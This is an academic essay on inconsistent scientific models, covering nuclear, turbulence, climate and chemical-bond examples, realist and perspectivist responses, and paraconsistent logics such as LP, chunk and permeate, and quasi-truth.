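Tan (2021), in *Inconsistent Idealizations and Inferentialism about Scientific Representation*, discusses the view that a model represents something by allowing people to draw conclusions about it. On this view, an inconsistent model would have unlimited power to represent, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Tan compares drawing such conclusions to exploiting a glitch in a game, as when a player finishes a race by slipping through a wall that the designers meant to be solid. The comparison is helpful, though it assumes that each part of a model has an agreed function.

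Giving users this role could also mean that a theory applies only to things somebody has actually modelled, so the Navier–Stokes equations wouldn't apply to a puddle nobody has studied. In *Users, Structures, and Representation*, Frisch finds this consequence unacceptable but thinks his account can deal with it.

### Processes and dispositions

The philosopher William Penn argues in *Models of the Nucleus* that the drop and shell models contradict each other about what sort of thing the nucleus is, including what it is made of and how it is arranged, but agree about the processes that occur in it. When physicists fire neutrons at uranium and find barium, something must have happened in between to connect the two. Penn counts these processes as part of the experiment, so he thinks experimental practice is enough to support claims about them. He thinks claims about what sort of thing the nucleus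 is need further premises that experiments cannot support.

Talking only about processes avoids the contradiction in some cases. A nucleus can stretch until it splits, and a neutron in the same nucleus can move to a higher orbit. But the liquid-drop and shell models also disagree about how often nucleons collide, which is itself a process. Experiments can help settle this disagreement, and they favour the shell model for undisturbed nuclei, since slow neutrons often cross a whole nucleus without colliding.

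Chakravartty proposes that models describe dispositions, meaning how something would behave in particular circumstances. A litre of water at room temperature dissolves about 360 grams of salt. If someone adds 400 grams, about 40 remain at the bottom, but nobody concludes that salt is both soluble and insoluble. Similarly, water is disposed to behave like a continuous medium when it flows in a river and like a collection of particles when a dye spreads through it. Water has both dispositions whichever model someone uses.

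Chemists can explain why salt does or doesn't dissolve by describing the forces between molecules, but Chakravartty doesn't think we always need such an explanation. For example, we can know from experiments that light produces wave-like effects in certain detectors without knowing why it behaves differently in others.

He compares "What is water?" to the question of why the bank robber Willie Sutton robbed banks, which can have two true answers. If the questioner wonders why Sutton didn't live honestly, the answer may be an unhappy childhood. If she wonders why he didn't rob shops, the answer is that banks have more money.

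Treating the models as descriptions of dispositions doesn't remove the contradiction when the circumstances are the same. The factory facing a $13 minimum wage is disposed to cut jobs in the competitive model and to add them in the single-employer model, and it can't have both dispositions. Lisciandra and Korbmacher argue more generally that assigning models to different contexts doesn't resolve the conflict when people use them to account for the same phenomenon.

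### Truth within a domain

Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, defend a version of effective realism. If a theory is correct in a limited domain, they think we should believe in the things it describes there, such as atoms and Newton's gravitational force, even though more fundamental theories describe the world differently. They even take the theory of caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists thought carried heat, to be approximately true in a restricted sense. Later theories kept some of the caloric theory's structure.

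Saatsi has objected that this leads to contradictions. In general relativity gravity isn't a force, so someone who believes in both Newton's force and Einstein's gravity seems to hold inconsistent beliefs. Ladyman and Lorenzetti reply that what exists depends on the scale, so mountains exist at the scale of landscapes but not at the scale of quantum physics.

On their view, the things that exist at a given scale are "real patterns", regularities that let people make predictions from far less information than a full description would require. For example, one can use a wave's position and speed to predict roughly when it will reach the shore, without tracking any water molecules.

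But scale alone doesn't separate Newton from Einstein, because both theories apply to the same navigation satellite. In Newton's physics, a clock on the satellite keeps pace with one on the ground. In Einstein's, it gains about 38 microseconds a day, long enough for light to travel 11 kilometres. Newton's physics is still right about the clocks to within one part in a billion, but then the two theories agree only because we allow a margin of error. Einstein's theory also explains why the margin is so small, because Newton's predictions follow from it approximately when gravity is weak and speeds are low. The claim that a theory is true within a domain is most convincing when, as here, a better theory shows where the domain ends.

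Another objection to Ladyman and Lorenzetti is that an antirealist could accept all this, since she can also talk about Newton's force when it is useful. They reply that, unlike her, they believe in an objective structure of possibilities and laws behind the patterns.

### Fluids and nuclei

Morrison thinks models of turbulence make different but compatible assumptions, whereas models of the nucleus contradict each other. This distinction is reasonable because every turbulence closure completes the same averaged Navier–Stokes equations, so people who use different closures agree about what a fluid is. The drop and shell models of the nucleus had no such shared basis when physicists first built them.

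The contrast between the nuclear models and the turbulence closures is less sharp now. Ab initio theory has supplied much of the missing connection between the nuclear models, and some turbulence closures contradict each other outright, for example about how air drifts in a square pipe.

A more serious conflict concerns Rayleigh–Taylor mixing, in which a heavy fluid on top of a light one falls through it in fingers. *A crisis for the verification and validation of turbulence simulations*, by Glimm, Cheng and colleagues, describes three algorithms for this problem. The Euler equations allow many solutions, and each algorithm uses a different and disputed physical principle to pick the right one.

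The disagreement affects a measurable quantity, the depth of the mixed layer. This depth grows roughly as αAgt², where t is time, g is gravitational acceleration, A depends on the two densities and α is a constant. Many simulations gave an α of about 0.025, while experiments gave about 0.06. The two values can't both be right for the same tank, whatever its regime.

### Climate ensembles

Lisciandra and Korbmacher argue that context cannot resolve the conflict between climate models, because scientists run many models of the same planet for the same purpose. In a recent generation of models, the predicted eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. The lowest and highest figures would be compatible only if each had a margin of error of 1.9 degrees. The lowest estimate would then range from −0.1 to 3.7 degrees, which is too wide to help a government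 plan flood defences.

Scientists can avoid contradicting themselves by not fully believing any one model. They treat the spread as a rough guide to their uncertainty and, as the philosopher Wendy Parker describes, look for results that hold across the models, such as the prediction that the climate will warm. This fits Frisch's view, because the scientists' claims are about the whole collection. But the models still contradict each other. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5 degrees Celsius of warming. If so, the models with the lowest and highest estimates are wrong.

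### The chemical bond

Chemists have two theories of how electrons hold a molecule together. Hiberty and Braïda (2018), in *Pleading for a Dual Molecular-Orbital/Valence-Bond Culture*, trace valence bond theory to a 1927 paper that explained the bond in the hydrogen molecule by pairing two electrons, one from each atom. In molecular orbital theory, each electron spreads over the whole molecule.

For hydrogen, the disagreement is easy to calculate. Let AB mean that the first electron is near atom A and the second is near atom B. The simplest valence bond description is AB + BA, so the electrons are never near the same atom. In the simplest molecular orbital description, each electron is in the combination A + B, which gives

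(A + B)(A + B) = AB + BA + AA + BB

All four arrangements have equal weight, so both electrons are near the same atom about half the time.

Chemists can improve the first description by adding a fraction λ of AA + BB. They can improve the second by subtracting a fraction c of (A − B)(A − B), which gives

(1 + c)(AB + BA) + (1 − c)(AA + BB)

This is the same description as the first one, with λ = (1 − c)/(1 + c). The best value of λ for hydrogen is about 0.25, which corresponds to c = 0.6. The table's estimates of how often the electrons are together ignore the overlap between the two atoms.

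| Description of hydrogen | Both electrons near the same atom | Binding energy (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple valence bond | 0% | 3.78 |
| Simple molecular orbital | 50% | 3.49 |
| Either one, improved | about 6% | 4.02 |
| Measured | | 4.75 |

Further terms bring both theories closer to the measured energy.

Even so, the theories' supporters argued for decades in what *Valence Bond Theory* calls "wars". Textbooks often present oxygen as a failure of valence bond theory. Liquid oxygen sticks to a magnet because each molecule has two unpaired electrons, but the usual drawing of its double bond pairs them all. Galbraith, Shaik and colleagues (2021), in *Valence Bond and Molecular Orbital*, reply that such supposed failures are misconceptions or misapplications of the theory. Valence bond theory also gives a magnetic molecule if it includes three-electron bonds.

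Both theories can account for methane's two ionization energies, although its four identical bonds might seem to imply only one. Removing an electron takes either about 14 or about 23 electronvolts, and molecular orbital theory has two energy levels that match these values. In valence bond theory, the electron could be missing from any of the four bonds, and these four possibilities mix. If the mixing has strength b, the calculation gives one state shifted by 3b and three shifted by −b. The difference is 4b, so the measured gap of 9 electronvolts makes b a little over 2 electronvolts.

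The full theories therefore don't contradict each other. The simple versions do, and chemists often use these in explanations, for instance by placing a pair of electrons in one particular bond. They can defend this as a convenient way to describe the molecule, but they would be wrong to claim that the two electrons in a hydrogen molecule are never near the same atom, or that they are near the same atom half the time.

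### Which contradictions are real?

Two models really contradict each other if people rely on them for the same quantity in the same conditions, and their answers differ by more than those people can tolerate. Some pairs of minimum-wage models, turbulence closures and climate models can do this. At least one model in each such pair is wrong, and only evidence can show which. Models of an infinitely deep ocean and a shallow one don't contradict each other in this way, and neither do models of flat ground and a round earth.

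Models can also contradict each other when their predictions agree. An economist contradicts herself if she explains a particular trade flow entirely by differences in technology and also entirely by the savings from making goods in large quantities. She can avoid this by saying that each cause accounts for part of the trade, but she needs evidence about how much, and she can't get that evidence from the equation the models share.

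## Can incompatible models all describe what is really there?

A sailor can use the formula for an infinitely deep ocean without believing that any ocean is infinitely deep. Scientific realists want to believe more than that a formula is useful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that there is a world that does not depend on what anyone thinks, that people can know about it, and that the terms in scientific theories refer to things in it. Their main evidence is the success of the best theories.

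Inconsistent models threaten this argument because they can't all be likely to be true. Suppose a realist gives the liquid-drop model and the shell model each a 90 percent chance of being true because both are so successful. If the two models can't both be true, their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one has a chance of 50 percent or less. With thirty models that all exclude each other, the average chance is at most about 3 percent.

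A realist can avoid the contradiction by saying that the models are only approximately true, but then she has to say what each one is approximately true about.

### Giere's perspectives

The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed a middle way in his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*. He compared scientific models to colour vision. A bee can see ultraviolet markings on a flower that looks plain yellow to a person. Both see a real flower, but what each sees depends on its eyes as well as the flower.

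Giere thought scientific instruments work the same way. A CAT scanner uses X-rays and produces a picture of the brain's structure, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays and produces a picture of its activity. Doctors choose between them according to what they want to know. Each picture shows the brain from a particular point of view.

Giere extended this to theories, arguing that models also select certain features of the world and leave out others. The usual model of a pendulum, for example, predicts that a pendulum one metre long takes 2.006 seconds to swing back and forth. A real pendulum that swings out 10 degrees on each side takes about 0.2 percent longer. Giere would say that the model is similar to the pendulum in certain respects, rather than true, and that whether it is similar enough depends on the purpose. It is good enough for someone with a stopwatch, but a clock whose maker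 relied on it would lose nearly three minutes a day.

Giere wanted this to be a kind of realism, but he later admitted that he had avoided giving an account of truth.

### Mere tools or contradictory properties

Morrison objects that perspectivism is really instrumentalism. Someone who thinks models are only tools for prediction can agree with everything Giere says about the pendulum. To be a realist, Giere would have to add that the model correctly describes some of the pendulum's properties. But if he says the same about the drop and shell models, he seems to attribute contradictory properties to the nucleus.

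According to Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, Chakravartty similarly takes perspectivists to hold either that facts independent of any perspective exist but nobody can know them, or that there are no such facts. He thinks Giere's instruments support neither claim. A detector may respond only to electric charge, but it doesn't follow that charge exists only relative to the detector, because charged bodies exert forces on each other whether or not anyone has a detector.

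A perspectivist could try to remove the contradiction by saying which perspective each claim is made from. *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs* gives the example of three people standing in a row. The person in the middle is on the right according to one neighbour and on the left according to the other, and these claims don't contradict each other. Similarly, the nucleus could be a fluid according to the drop model and a set of orbits according to the shell model.

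The problem with this comparison is that someone in the row who knows where the neighbours are standing and which way they face can work out what each of them will see, but nobody can work out the orbits of the nucleons from the liquid drop model alone.

Rueger (2005), in *Perspectival models and theory unification*, argued that when incompatible models are different approximations to one unified theory, realists should treat them like views of one object from different places. The deep-ocean and shallow-ocean formulas for wave speed are an example, because both are limits of the full formula.

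But Rueger (2016), in *Perspectival realism and incompatible models*, concluded that such relations between models are all a realist needs to deal with incompatible models. Ordinary realists had been using these relations long before anyone called models perspectives, so perspectivism has no clear advantage here. He still thinks the relations involve a narrower kind of perspective, which is part of the models themselves.

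This objection seems right. Physicists have made progress in reconciling the drop and shell models by working out how the two relate to each other and to the forces between nucleons, and they would have had to do this whatever philosophers called the models.

### Truth and justification

Massimi has defended perspectivism in three stages, changing what the view is about. In 2012 she argued that perspectives affect how people justify their beliefs but not whether the beliefs are true. For example, J. J. Thomson bent cathode rays with a magnet in 1897 and concluded that they consisted of negatively charged particles. On Massimi's view, the particles' charge does not depend on anyone's perspective, but Thomson's justification for believing in it depended on his instruments and what he knew about them.

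She also argued that realists such as Chakravartty need something like this. A realist might say that Thomson could trust his apparatus because it reliably detects charge. But if his only evidence for its reliability is what the apparatus showed him, he is reasoning in a circle, because the apparatus would pass that test even if it were unreliable.

Perspectivists can use the distinction between truth and justification to answer the charge that they make facts depend on us, but the distinction does not reconcile inconsistent models of the nucleus. Two groups of physicists can both have good reasons for their beliefs, but if the beliefs contradict each other, at least one group is wrong.

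### Two hidden premises

Massimi argued in 2018 that inconsistent models threaten realism only if we make two assumptions. The first is that an accurate model must match its target feature by feature, including some of the target's essential properties. The second is that each true claim is true because of some state of affairs in which a thing has essential properties.

She argues against the demand for matching features by comparing a scientific model of the Forth Bridge in Scotland with her son's Meccano version and a picture of the bridge on a stamp. All three match the real bridge in some ways, and the stamp even shows the right number of pillars. But only the first is a scientific model, so matching is not enough to make something a scientific model.

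That is true, but it doesn't weaken the problem much. The problem arises because realists think successful models are accurate, and this doesn't require them to believe that every accurate picture is a scientific model.

Her argument about true claims uses the example of eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston. If their claims were true from their perspective, something must have made them true. Nothing real could have done so, because phlogiston doesn't exist. If something fictional did, then the phlogiston theory meets the realist's test as well as the oxygen theory does. This is a good argument against saying that claims are true from a perspective, but a realist can say that the chemists were wrong.

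A referee suggested to Massimi that the problem needs neither premise, because two models can make contradictory claims. She replied that the claims conflict only if we take both models to represent their target accurately. Treating the models as make-believe avoids the conflict, but she agrees that it also means giving up realism. The referee's point therefore still stands for realists. The drop and shell models can't both be right about the distance a nucleon travels between collisions, even if that distance is not an essential property of a nucleus.

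### Models of what might exist

In the same paper, Massimi proposes that some models are meant to explore what is possible, not to describe things scientists already know to exist. Her examples come from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator where physicists were looking for supersymmetric particles, which are hypothetical partners of the known particles. Nobody had observed one when she wrote.

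The simplest supersymmetric theory has about 120 adjustable numbers, and physicists often use a version with only 19. The team running ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, began with 500 million combinations of values for these 19 and studied 310,327 that fitted the known mass of the Higgs boson and other constraints. Each combination is a separate model with its own list of particle masses. In one, the partner of the Higgs boson has a mass of 2,800 GeV, and in another 4,000 GeV (a proton's is a little under 1 GeV). The team used the collider's data to rule out as many combinations as it could.

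The team running another detector, CMS, used simplified models that ignore almost everything except two masses. In one of these models, a heavy particle, the top squark, decays into a known particle and a lighter hypothetical one, the neutralino. For each pair of masses, physicists calculate how many extra collisions of a certain kind they should see. They rule the pair out if it would give them less than a 5 percent chance of seeing as few as they did.

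Suppose known physics predicts 10 such collisions, and a top squark with a certain mass would add another 10. If the physicists count only 10, they can rule out that mass, because with 20 expected they would count 10 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time. If the top squark would add only 5, that chance is about 12 percent, and they can't rule out the mass. Physicists with quite different theories can use the result, as long as their theories include the same decay.

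Massimi is right that inconsistent models are useful here and that a realist can welcome them. Ruling out possibilities is progress towards finding out what exists, even if physicists end up ruling out all of them. But nobody at the collider believes that two of these models are accurate at once. They are rival guesses, and physicists hope to eliminate all but one. So the collider examples show that realists can accept inconsistent models while physicists are still searching. The difficult case is when physicists keep using such models together, as nuclear physicists have done for decades with the drop formula and the shell model.

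### Back to the nucleus

Massimi (2022) developed a fuller theory in her book *Perspectival Realism*, where she discussed the nucleus again. She now defines a scientific perspective as the whole practice of a community at a particular time, including what it claims to know, the instruments and theories it uses, and the principles by which it judges them. She asks how such communities come to have reliable knowledge together.

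Ritchie (2023), in *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, a review that Massimi checked in draft, describes how this works for the shell model:

1. Meteorologists sent up balloons and found that the proportions of the gases in the lower atmosphere do not change with height.
2. Scientists who studied rocks and meteorites found that nuclei with certain numbers of neutrons are common in both.
3. Together these findings suggested a stable pattern in which nuclei are abundant, and physicists looked for a model of the nucleus that would explain it.
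4. The shell model let them infer that nuclei with magic numbers should be especially stable, if one thinks of the nucleus in that way.
5. Physicists could check this inference against evidence from the other communities, and later models kept the spin-orbit effect that explains it.

Massimi calls models "inferential blueprints" because different communities can draw conclusions from them and revise them, much as builders and plumbers can work from the same plan. From a single model, scientists can learn only how things might be. By checking across perspectives, they eventually learn that certain features of the world depend on each other, and these dependencies are the same from every perspective.

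Knowing such a dependency also means knowing its limits. Ritchie's example is that if a nucleus had 82 protons, it would be stable. Taken literally, this is false, because lead-210 has 82 protons and a half-life of about 22 years. The reliable claim is that a nucleus with a magic number of protons or neutrons is more tightly bound than a smooth formula predicts.

### The critics

Ritchie admires the book but finds one part puzzling. Massimi says that the dependencies are real whatever anyone's perspective, but that phenomena, such as the bending of cathode rays, are partly a matter of what communities are able to infer. Ritchie asks why she doesn't just say that the communities discover parts of the dependencies. One could go further and argue that, since the dependencies make the view realist and don't depend on any perspective, an ordinary realist could accept them and treat the rest as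 a history of how people found them.

Saatsi reaches a similar position from the realist side. Massimi and McCoy, who edited the 2020 collection *Understanding Perspectivism*, describe his chapter as an attempt to fit perspectives into a modest realism. In his view, scientists make progress when they can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, even if they hold false beliefs about what things are. His main example is the rainbow. Descartes was badly mistaken about what light is, but he could explain why rainbows appear at an angle of about 42 degrees. The same calculation shows that the angle would be about 23 degrees if raindrops were made of ordinary glass.

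Massimi asks how different communities manage to reach the same conclusion, but Potochnik, in *Perspectival Realism. By Michela Massimi*, questions whether we should expect them to. Her main example, taken from Longino's work, is aggression, which geneticists and neuroscientists define differently because they have different tools and aims. They may never agree, and may have no reason to. She also suspects that in Massimi's examples of communities learning from each other, the people involved may already share much of one perspective.

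Potochnik is also unsure that science reveals natural kinds, the categories into which nature is supposed to be divided. Scientists may sort the same things into overlapping groups for different purposes. Massimi can accept some of this. Ritchie explains that Massimi is untroubled by disagreement over whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is water. A chemist who cares about atomic structure may say it is, while a biologist may say it isn't because it is poisonous. But Potochnik reads Massimi as expecting such differences to be settled eventually, and thinks a realist could instead aim for knowledge of patterns that hold across some groups and not others.

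Whether research communities converge is partly a factual question, and the answer probably varies by field. Nuclear physicists have converged a good deal on how nucleons behave, but researchers on aggression have not converged in the same way.

### When the models disagree about a new case

Perspectival realism is most useful if it helps someone decide what to believe when models disagree. Suppose nobody had measured how much energy it takes to remove a neutron from lead-209. The shell model implies a lower figure than the drop formula does, because lead-209 has one neutron outside a full shell. A physicist following Massimi's method would look for other evidence of a full shell at 126 neutrons, such as measurements of neighbouring nuclei. There is plenty of it, so she would correctly expect the lower figure.

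This is good advice, but an ordinary realist would give it too. It also stops helping when there is little evidence to compare. For example, physicists don't agree on the next magic number of protons after 82, because different models predict 114, 120 or 126. Each model supports a conditional claim, such as "if the nucleus is like this, then 120 protons will be especially stable", and all these claims can be true together. But a physicist can't learn from them which nucleus will last longest, and she can't look for the answer in meteorites, because such heavy nuclei decay too quickly to be found there.

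Massimi could reply that the models still help physicists decide where to look, as they did at the collider, and that physicists should choose between them. She agrees with Morrison that the scientific problem, not philosophy, has to justify using a perspective. Leaving the choice to physicists is reasonable, but it gives the user a list of possibilities and no way to weigh them.

Agreement between models can also mislead the user. For a wave 100 metres long in water 16 metres deep, the deep-ocean and shallow-ocean formulas both give a speed of 12.5 metres per second, but the wave travels at about 10.9. Both formulas are outside their regimes at that depth, and both overestimate the speed. Someone who knew only these two models might take their agreement as strong evidence, but would need the full formula that connects them to get the right speed.

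## Can one reason from inconsistent assumptions without proving everything?

In classical logic, anyone who assumes both the builder's flat ground and the navigator's round earth can prove anything about a bridge. Logicians call this explosion, and they call a logic without it paraconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), such logics have little else in common. Some change the rules of inference, while others keep most of the classical rules but limit which assumptions people can use together.

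### A third truth value

Perhaps the simplest method is to add a third truth value. In LP, a logic that Graham Priest published in 1979, a statement can be true, false or both. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. The values are ranked with "true" highest, "both" in the middle and "false" lowest. An "or" statement takes the higher value of its two halves, and an "and" statement takes the lower. An argument is valid if its conclusion is "true" or "both" whenever every premise is "true" or "both".

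The last step of the bridge proof, called disjunctive syllogism, goes from "the ground is flat or the bridge will never fall" and "the ground is not flat" to "the bridge will never fall". To test whether this step is valid in LP, we suppose the conclusion is false and look for a way to make both premises acceptable.

| The ground is flat | The ground is not flat | The bridge will never fall | Flat, or will never fall |
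|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | true |
| both | both | false | both |
| false | true | false | false |

In the first and third rows, one of the premises is false, so neither row is a counterexample. Classical logic has only these two rows, so the step is valid there. In the middle row, each premise has the value "both" and the conclusion is false, so the step is invalid in LP and the proof fails.

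LP also gives up modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and A to B, when "if A then B" means "not A, or B", as it does in classical logic. If A is both true and false and B is only false, the premises are acceptable but the conclusion isn't. Proof by contradiction fails too. These are large losses. For example, an engineer who accepts that any flow below a certain Reynolds number is laminar, and that her flow is below it, could not use LP to conclude that her flow is laminar.

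Logicians have tried to recover some of what LP loses. One way is to add a second kind of "if" for which modus ponens holds. Another is adaptive logic, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered. It allows disjunctive syllogism until a contradiction turns up. Suppose an engineer's notes contain these statements:

- The valve is closed.
- The valve is open or the tank is empty.
- The pipe is wet.
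- The pipe is dry or water is flowing.
- No water is flowing or the valve is open.

She infers from the first two that the tank is empty. Later she infers from the other three that the valve is open. Her notes now contradict each other about the valve, so she has to withdraw her conclusion about the tank.

Priest thinks that some contradictions are true, such as the one that follows from the sentence "This sentence is not true". But one can use LP without agreeing with him, because the value "both" could mean only that someone has been told a statement and its negation, as when two clerks make conflicting entries in a database.

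A different approach starts from the fact that the builder and the navigator are each consistent. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a logic of discussions, in which a statement holds if at least one participant asserts it. "The ground is flat" holds and so does "the ground is not flat", but "the ground is flat and not flat" doesn't, because neither participant asserts it. The logic blocks explosion by not allowing statements from different participants to be joined. This restriction is too strict for an engineer who follows Prandtl, since she has to use a speed from the frictionless model in the viscous one.

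### Letting only some results through

Bryson Brown and Priest offered a way to permit such transfers in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). It works like this:

1. Divide the assumptions into chunks, each of which is consistent.
2. Draw conclusions within each chunk by ordinary logic.
3. Copy only certain kinds of conclusion, chosen in advance, from one chunk to another. Draw further conclusions there, and repeat as often as necessary.
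4. Accept whatever follows in one chunk, also chosen in advance.

Their first example was the early calculus. To find the slope of the curve y = x², Newton and Leibniz increased x by a small amount o and divided the change in y by o:

((x + o)² − x²)/o = (2xo + o²)/o = 2x + o

To find the slope of x², early users of calculus divided by a small increment o, which makes sense only if o is not zero. They then dropped the remaining o and gave the slope as 2x, as if o were zero. Bishop George Berkeley ridiculed this in 1734.

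In chunk and permeate, the first chunk contains ordinary algebra and the assumption that o is not zero, and it gives a slope of 2x + o. Only equations for the slope may pass to the second chunk, which contains the assumption that o is zero. There the slope becomes 2x, or 6 when x is 3, and neither chunk contains a contradiction.

The restriction on what passes from the first chunk to the second is essential. In the first chunk, o × (1/o) = 1. If this equation also passed to the second chunk, it would become 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number would then make that number equal 0, so all numbers would be equal. LP would not prevent this, because the algebra never uses the word "not". Heyninck and Heeffer's *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus* shows that a reconstruction of the early calculus with a weaker "not" still proves everything, possibly for a similar reason. It also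 identifies conceptual and technical faults in the chunk and permeate version, and proposes an adaptive logic instead.

Brown and Priest (2015) point out in *Chunk and permeate II* that explosion returns if step 3 automatically lets through everything consistent with the receiving chunk. The navigator assumes that the ground is not flat. In classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so he can prove "if the ground is flat, the bridge will never fall". This is consistent with the builder's assumptions, so it passes into her chunk. She assumes that the ground is flat, so she concludes that the bridge will never fall. She could derive "the bridge will fall tomorrow" in the same way.

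### Bohr's hydrogen atom

Brown and Priest's second example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, in which an electron circles a proton. According to classical electrodynamics, a charged particle that moves in a circle gives off light and loses energy, so the electron should spiral into the proton in about a hundred-billionth of a second. Bohr assumed that it could stay in certain orbits without giving off light. But physicists still needed classical electrodynamics to understand the instruments that measured hydrogen's light.

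Brown and Priest put Bohr's assumptions in one chunk and classical electrodynamics in another. For the derivation within Bohr's chunk, let m be the electron's mass, v its speed and r the radius of its orbit, in units where the attraction between the electron and the proton is e²/r².

1. The attraction keeps the electron in its circle, so e²/r² = mv²/r.
2. Bohr allowed only orbits whose angular momentum is a whole number n times a constant ħ, so mvr = nħ.
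3. Together these give r = n²ħ²/(me²), which is 0.053 nanometres for the smallest orbit.
4. The energy of the electron is then −e²/2r, or −13.6/n² electronvolts.
5. When the electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom gives off light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant.

When the electron in a hydrogen atom jumps from n = 3 to n = 2, it releases 1.89 electronvolts as light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. The frequency of this light can pass into the classical chunk, which describes how a spectrometer spreads light out. With a grating of 500 lines per millimetre, the light should appear at an angle of about 19 degrees, and hydrogen does have a red line there. Bohr's own constant for the frequencies was about 6 percent too low, because physicists had not yet measured the electron's properties precisely.

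The classical rule that circling charges radiate must not pass into Bohr's chunk, or the orbits there could not be stable. Yet that chunk contains one piece of classical physics, the law of electrical attraction in step 1. Logic gives no reason to keep the attraction and drop the radiation, so Bohr had to guess that this was the right place to divide the theory.

Brown (2017), in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, applies the method to regional climate models. Scientists run a detailed model of one region inside a coarser model of the whole planet, and regularly correct the regional model near its edge. If the regional model gives 12 degrees at a point on the edge and the global model gives 14, the program might replace the 12 with 13. Brown keeps these values from contradicting each other by sending the regional result to the global chunk, calculating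 the correction there and returning the corrected value under a new label.

This reconstruction is accurate but less impressive than the one for Bohr's atom, because one can remove the contradiction by distinguishing the temperature before the correction from the temperature after it, as programmers do without thinking about logic. Brown himself says that the scientists are right not to worry about the contradiction, since the two models don't disagree about any fundamental principle.

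### Quasi-truth

Another proposal, quasi-truth, is about which statements someone can accept. The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa, a founder of paraconsistent logic, developed it with several colleagues. He and the philosopher Steven French applied it to science in their 2003 book *Science and Partial Truth*.

Logicians usually evaluate statements in a structure, a set of objects together with a definite answer to whether each property or relation holds of them. In a partial structure, some of the answers are open. A full extension fills in the open answers while keeping the settled ones and making true any other statements already accepted. A statement is quasi-true if it is true in at least one of these extensions.

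Suppose an engineer has found that the flow in the left half of a pipe is turbulent but has not measured the right half.

| | Left half | Right half | "The flow is turbulent in both halves" | "The flow is laminar in one half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial structure | turbulent | open | | |
| First extension | turbulent | turbulent | true | false |
| Second extension | turbulent | laminar | false | true |

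The two statements in the table contradict each other, but each is true in one of the extensions, so each is quasi-true. No extension makes both true, so their conjunction isn't quasi-true and can't be used as a premise for explosion. "The flow is laminar in both halves" isn't quasi-true either. If the engineer had also accepted that the two halves always match, only the first statement would still be quasi-true.

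Quasi-truth suits scientists who have rival guesses about something nobody has measured, such as whether 114, 120 or 126 is the next magic number of protons. It is less helpful when scientists know that a model is false. The ocean is about 4 kilometres deep, so "the ocean is infinitely deep" can be quasi-true only in a structure that leaves the depth open, even though oceanographers have measured it. Likewise, the drop model's assumption that nucleons constantly collide can be quasi-true only if the structure leaves open how often they collide. Whether scientists can use such an assumption then depends on which facts they leave open, just as it depends on how they choose the chunks in Brown and Priest's method.

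### Did anyone believe the contradictions?

Vickers (2013), in *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, argues that philosophers should stop asking whether "the theory" of the atom or of the calculus was inconsistent, because they can't agree on what belongs to a theory. According to Bangu's (2014) review of the book, Vickers instead asks whether a historically important scientist was committed to a particular set of contradictory claims. The answer is usually no. Newton had a private justification of the calculus much like the modern one, which uses limits, and Leibniz denied in letters that his infinitely small quantities existed.

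Vickers adds that one can treat the early calculus as a recipe. A recipe in which people divide by o and later drop it isn't inconsistent as long as it never gives a wrong answer or two different answers to the same question, and the early calculus never did either.

Bangu counts only two real inconsistencies in the book. Wolfgang Pauli derived the first from Bohr's postulates and Paul Ehrenfest's principle about slow changes. Slowly changing the electric and magnetic fields around a hydrogen atom can turn an orbit that the theory allows into one that it forbids. The second, which is less clear-cut, arises when people apply Newton's theory of gravity to an infinite universe evenly filled with matter. Brown, in his essay review *Peter Vickers*, reads the book as finding no real cases.

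The infinite universe shows how scientists can reason from inconsistent assumptions without any special logic. To calculate the force on a star, one can choose any point as a centre and add up the matter in spherical shells around it. The shells beyond the star exert no net force on it, and the matter inside pulls it towards the centre with a force proportional to its distance from that centre. Since the choice of centre is arbitrary, the star seems to accelerate towards every point at once.

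Suppose two stars lie on a line at positions 2 and 5, and each accelerates towards the centre at a rate equal to its distance from it. If the centre is at 0, their accelerations are −2 and −5. If it is at 10, they are +8 and +5. Either way, the second star's acceleration is 3 less than the first's. Cosmologists can therefore use the theory to work out how the stars move relative to each other and ignore its predictions about which way any one star falls.

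The philosopher John Norton concluded from this case that scientists control contradictions by thinking about the physics, not by changing their logic. The astronomers who used Newton's theory never derived arbitrary conclusions from it, and they didn't need LP to avoid doing so.

Brown accepts that scientists have typically not adopted a special logic, and that some didn't believe everything they used. But he thinks Vickers's argument about belief leaves the harder question open, because someone who only pretends that o is not zero, and later pretends that it is, still needs a way to reason that doesn't prove everything. Šešelja (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration*, similarly separates the historical question of whether scientists accept contradictions from the logical question of how anyone could reason from them. She adds that a scientist can think a theory is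 worth pursuing without accepting it, which is probably how many physicists regarded Bohr's atom.

Brown is right that these are separate questions, but on the calculus the two sides are closer than they seem. Vickers's recipe specifies when to treat o as nonzero, what to write down, and when to treat o as zero. Brown and Priest's chunks contain the same instructions. The recipe is consistent because it never requires carrying o × (1/o) = 1 into the last step.

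The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also softened its 2013 claim that the reasoning behind Bohr's atom "must have been paraconsistent" by adding "arguably" in its 2026 revision.

### What do the formal systems add?

Brown admits that no formal test identifies the right chunks or the right rule for what passes between them. He and Priest design a structure to allow the conclusions scientists actually drew and block the rest, so its fit with those conclusions is not evidence that the scientists reasoned that way.

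Consistency within each chunk also doesn't guarantee that the conclusions are true. If the second chunk in the slope calculation assumed that o is 1 instead of 0, both chunks would still be consistent, but the slope at x = 3 would come out as 7 instead of 6.

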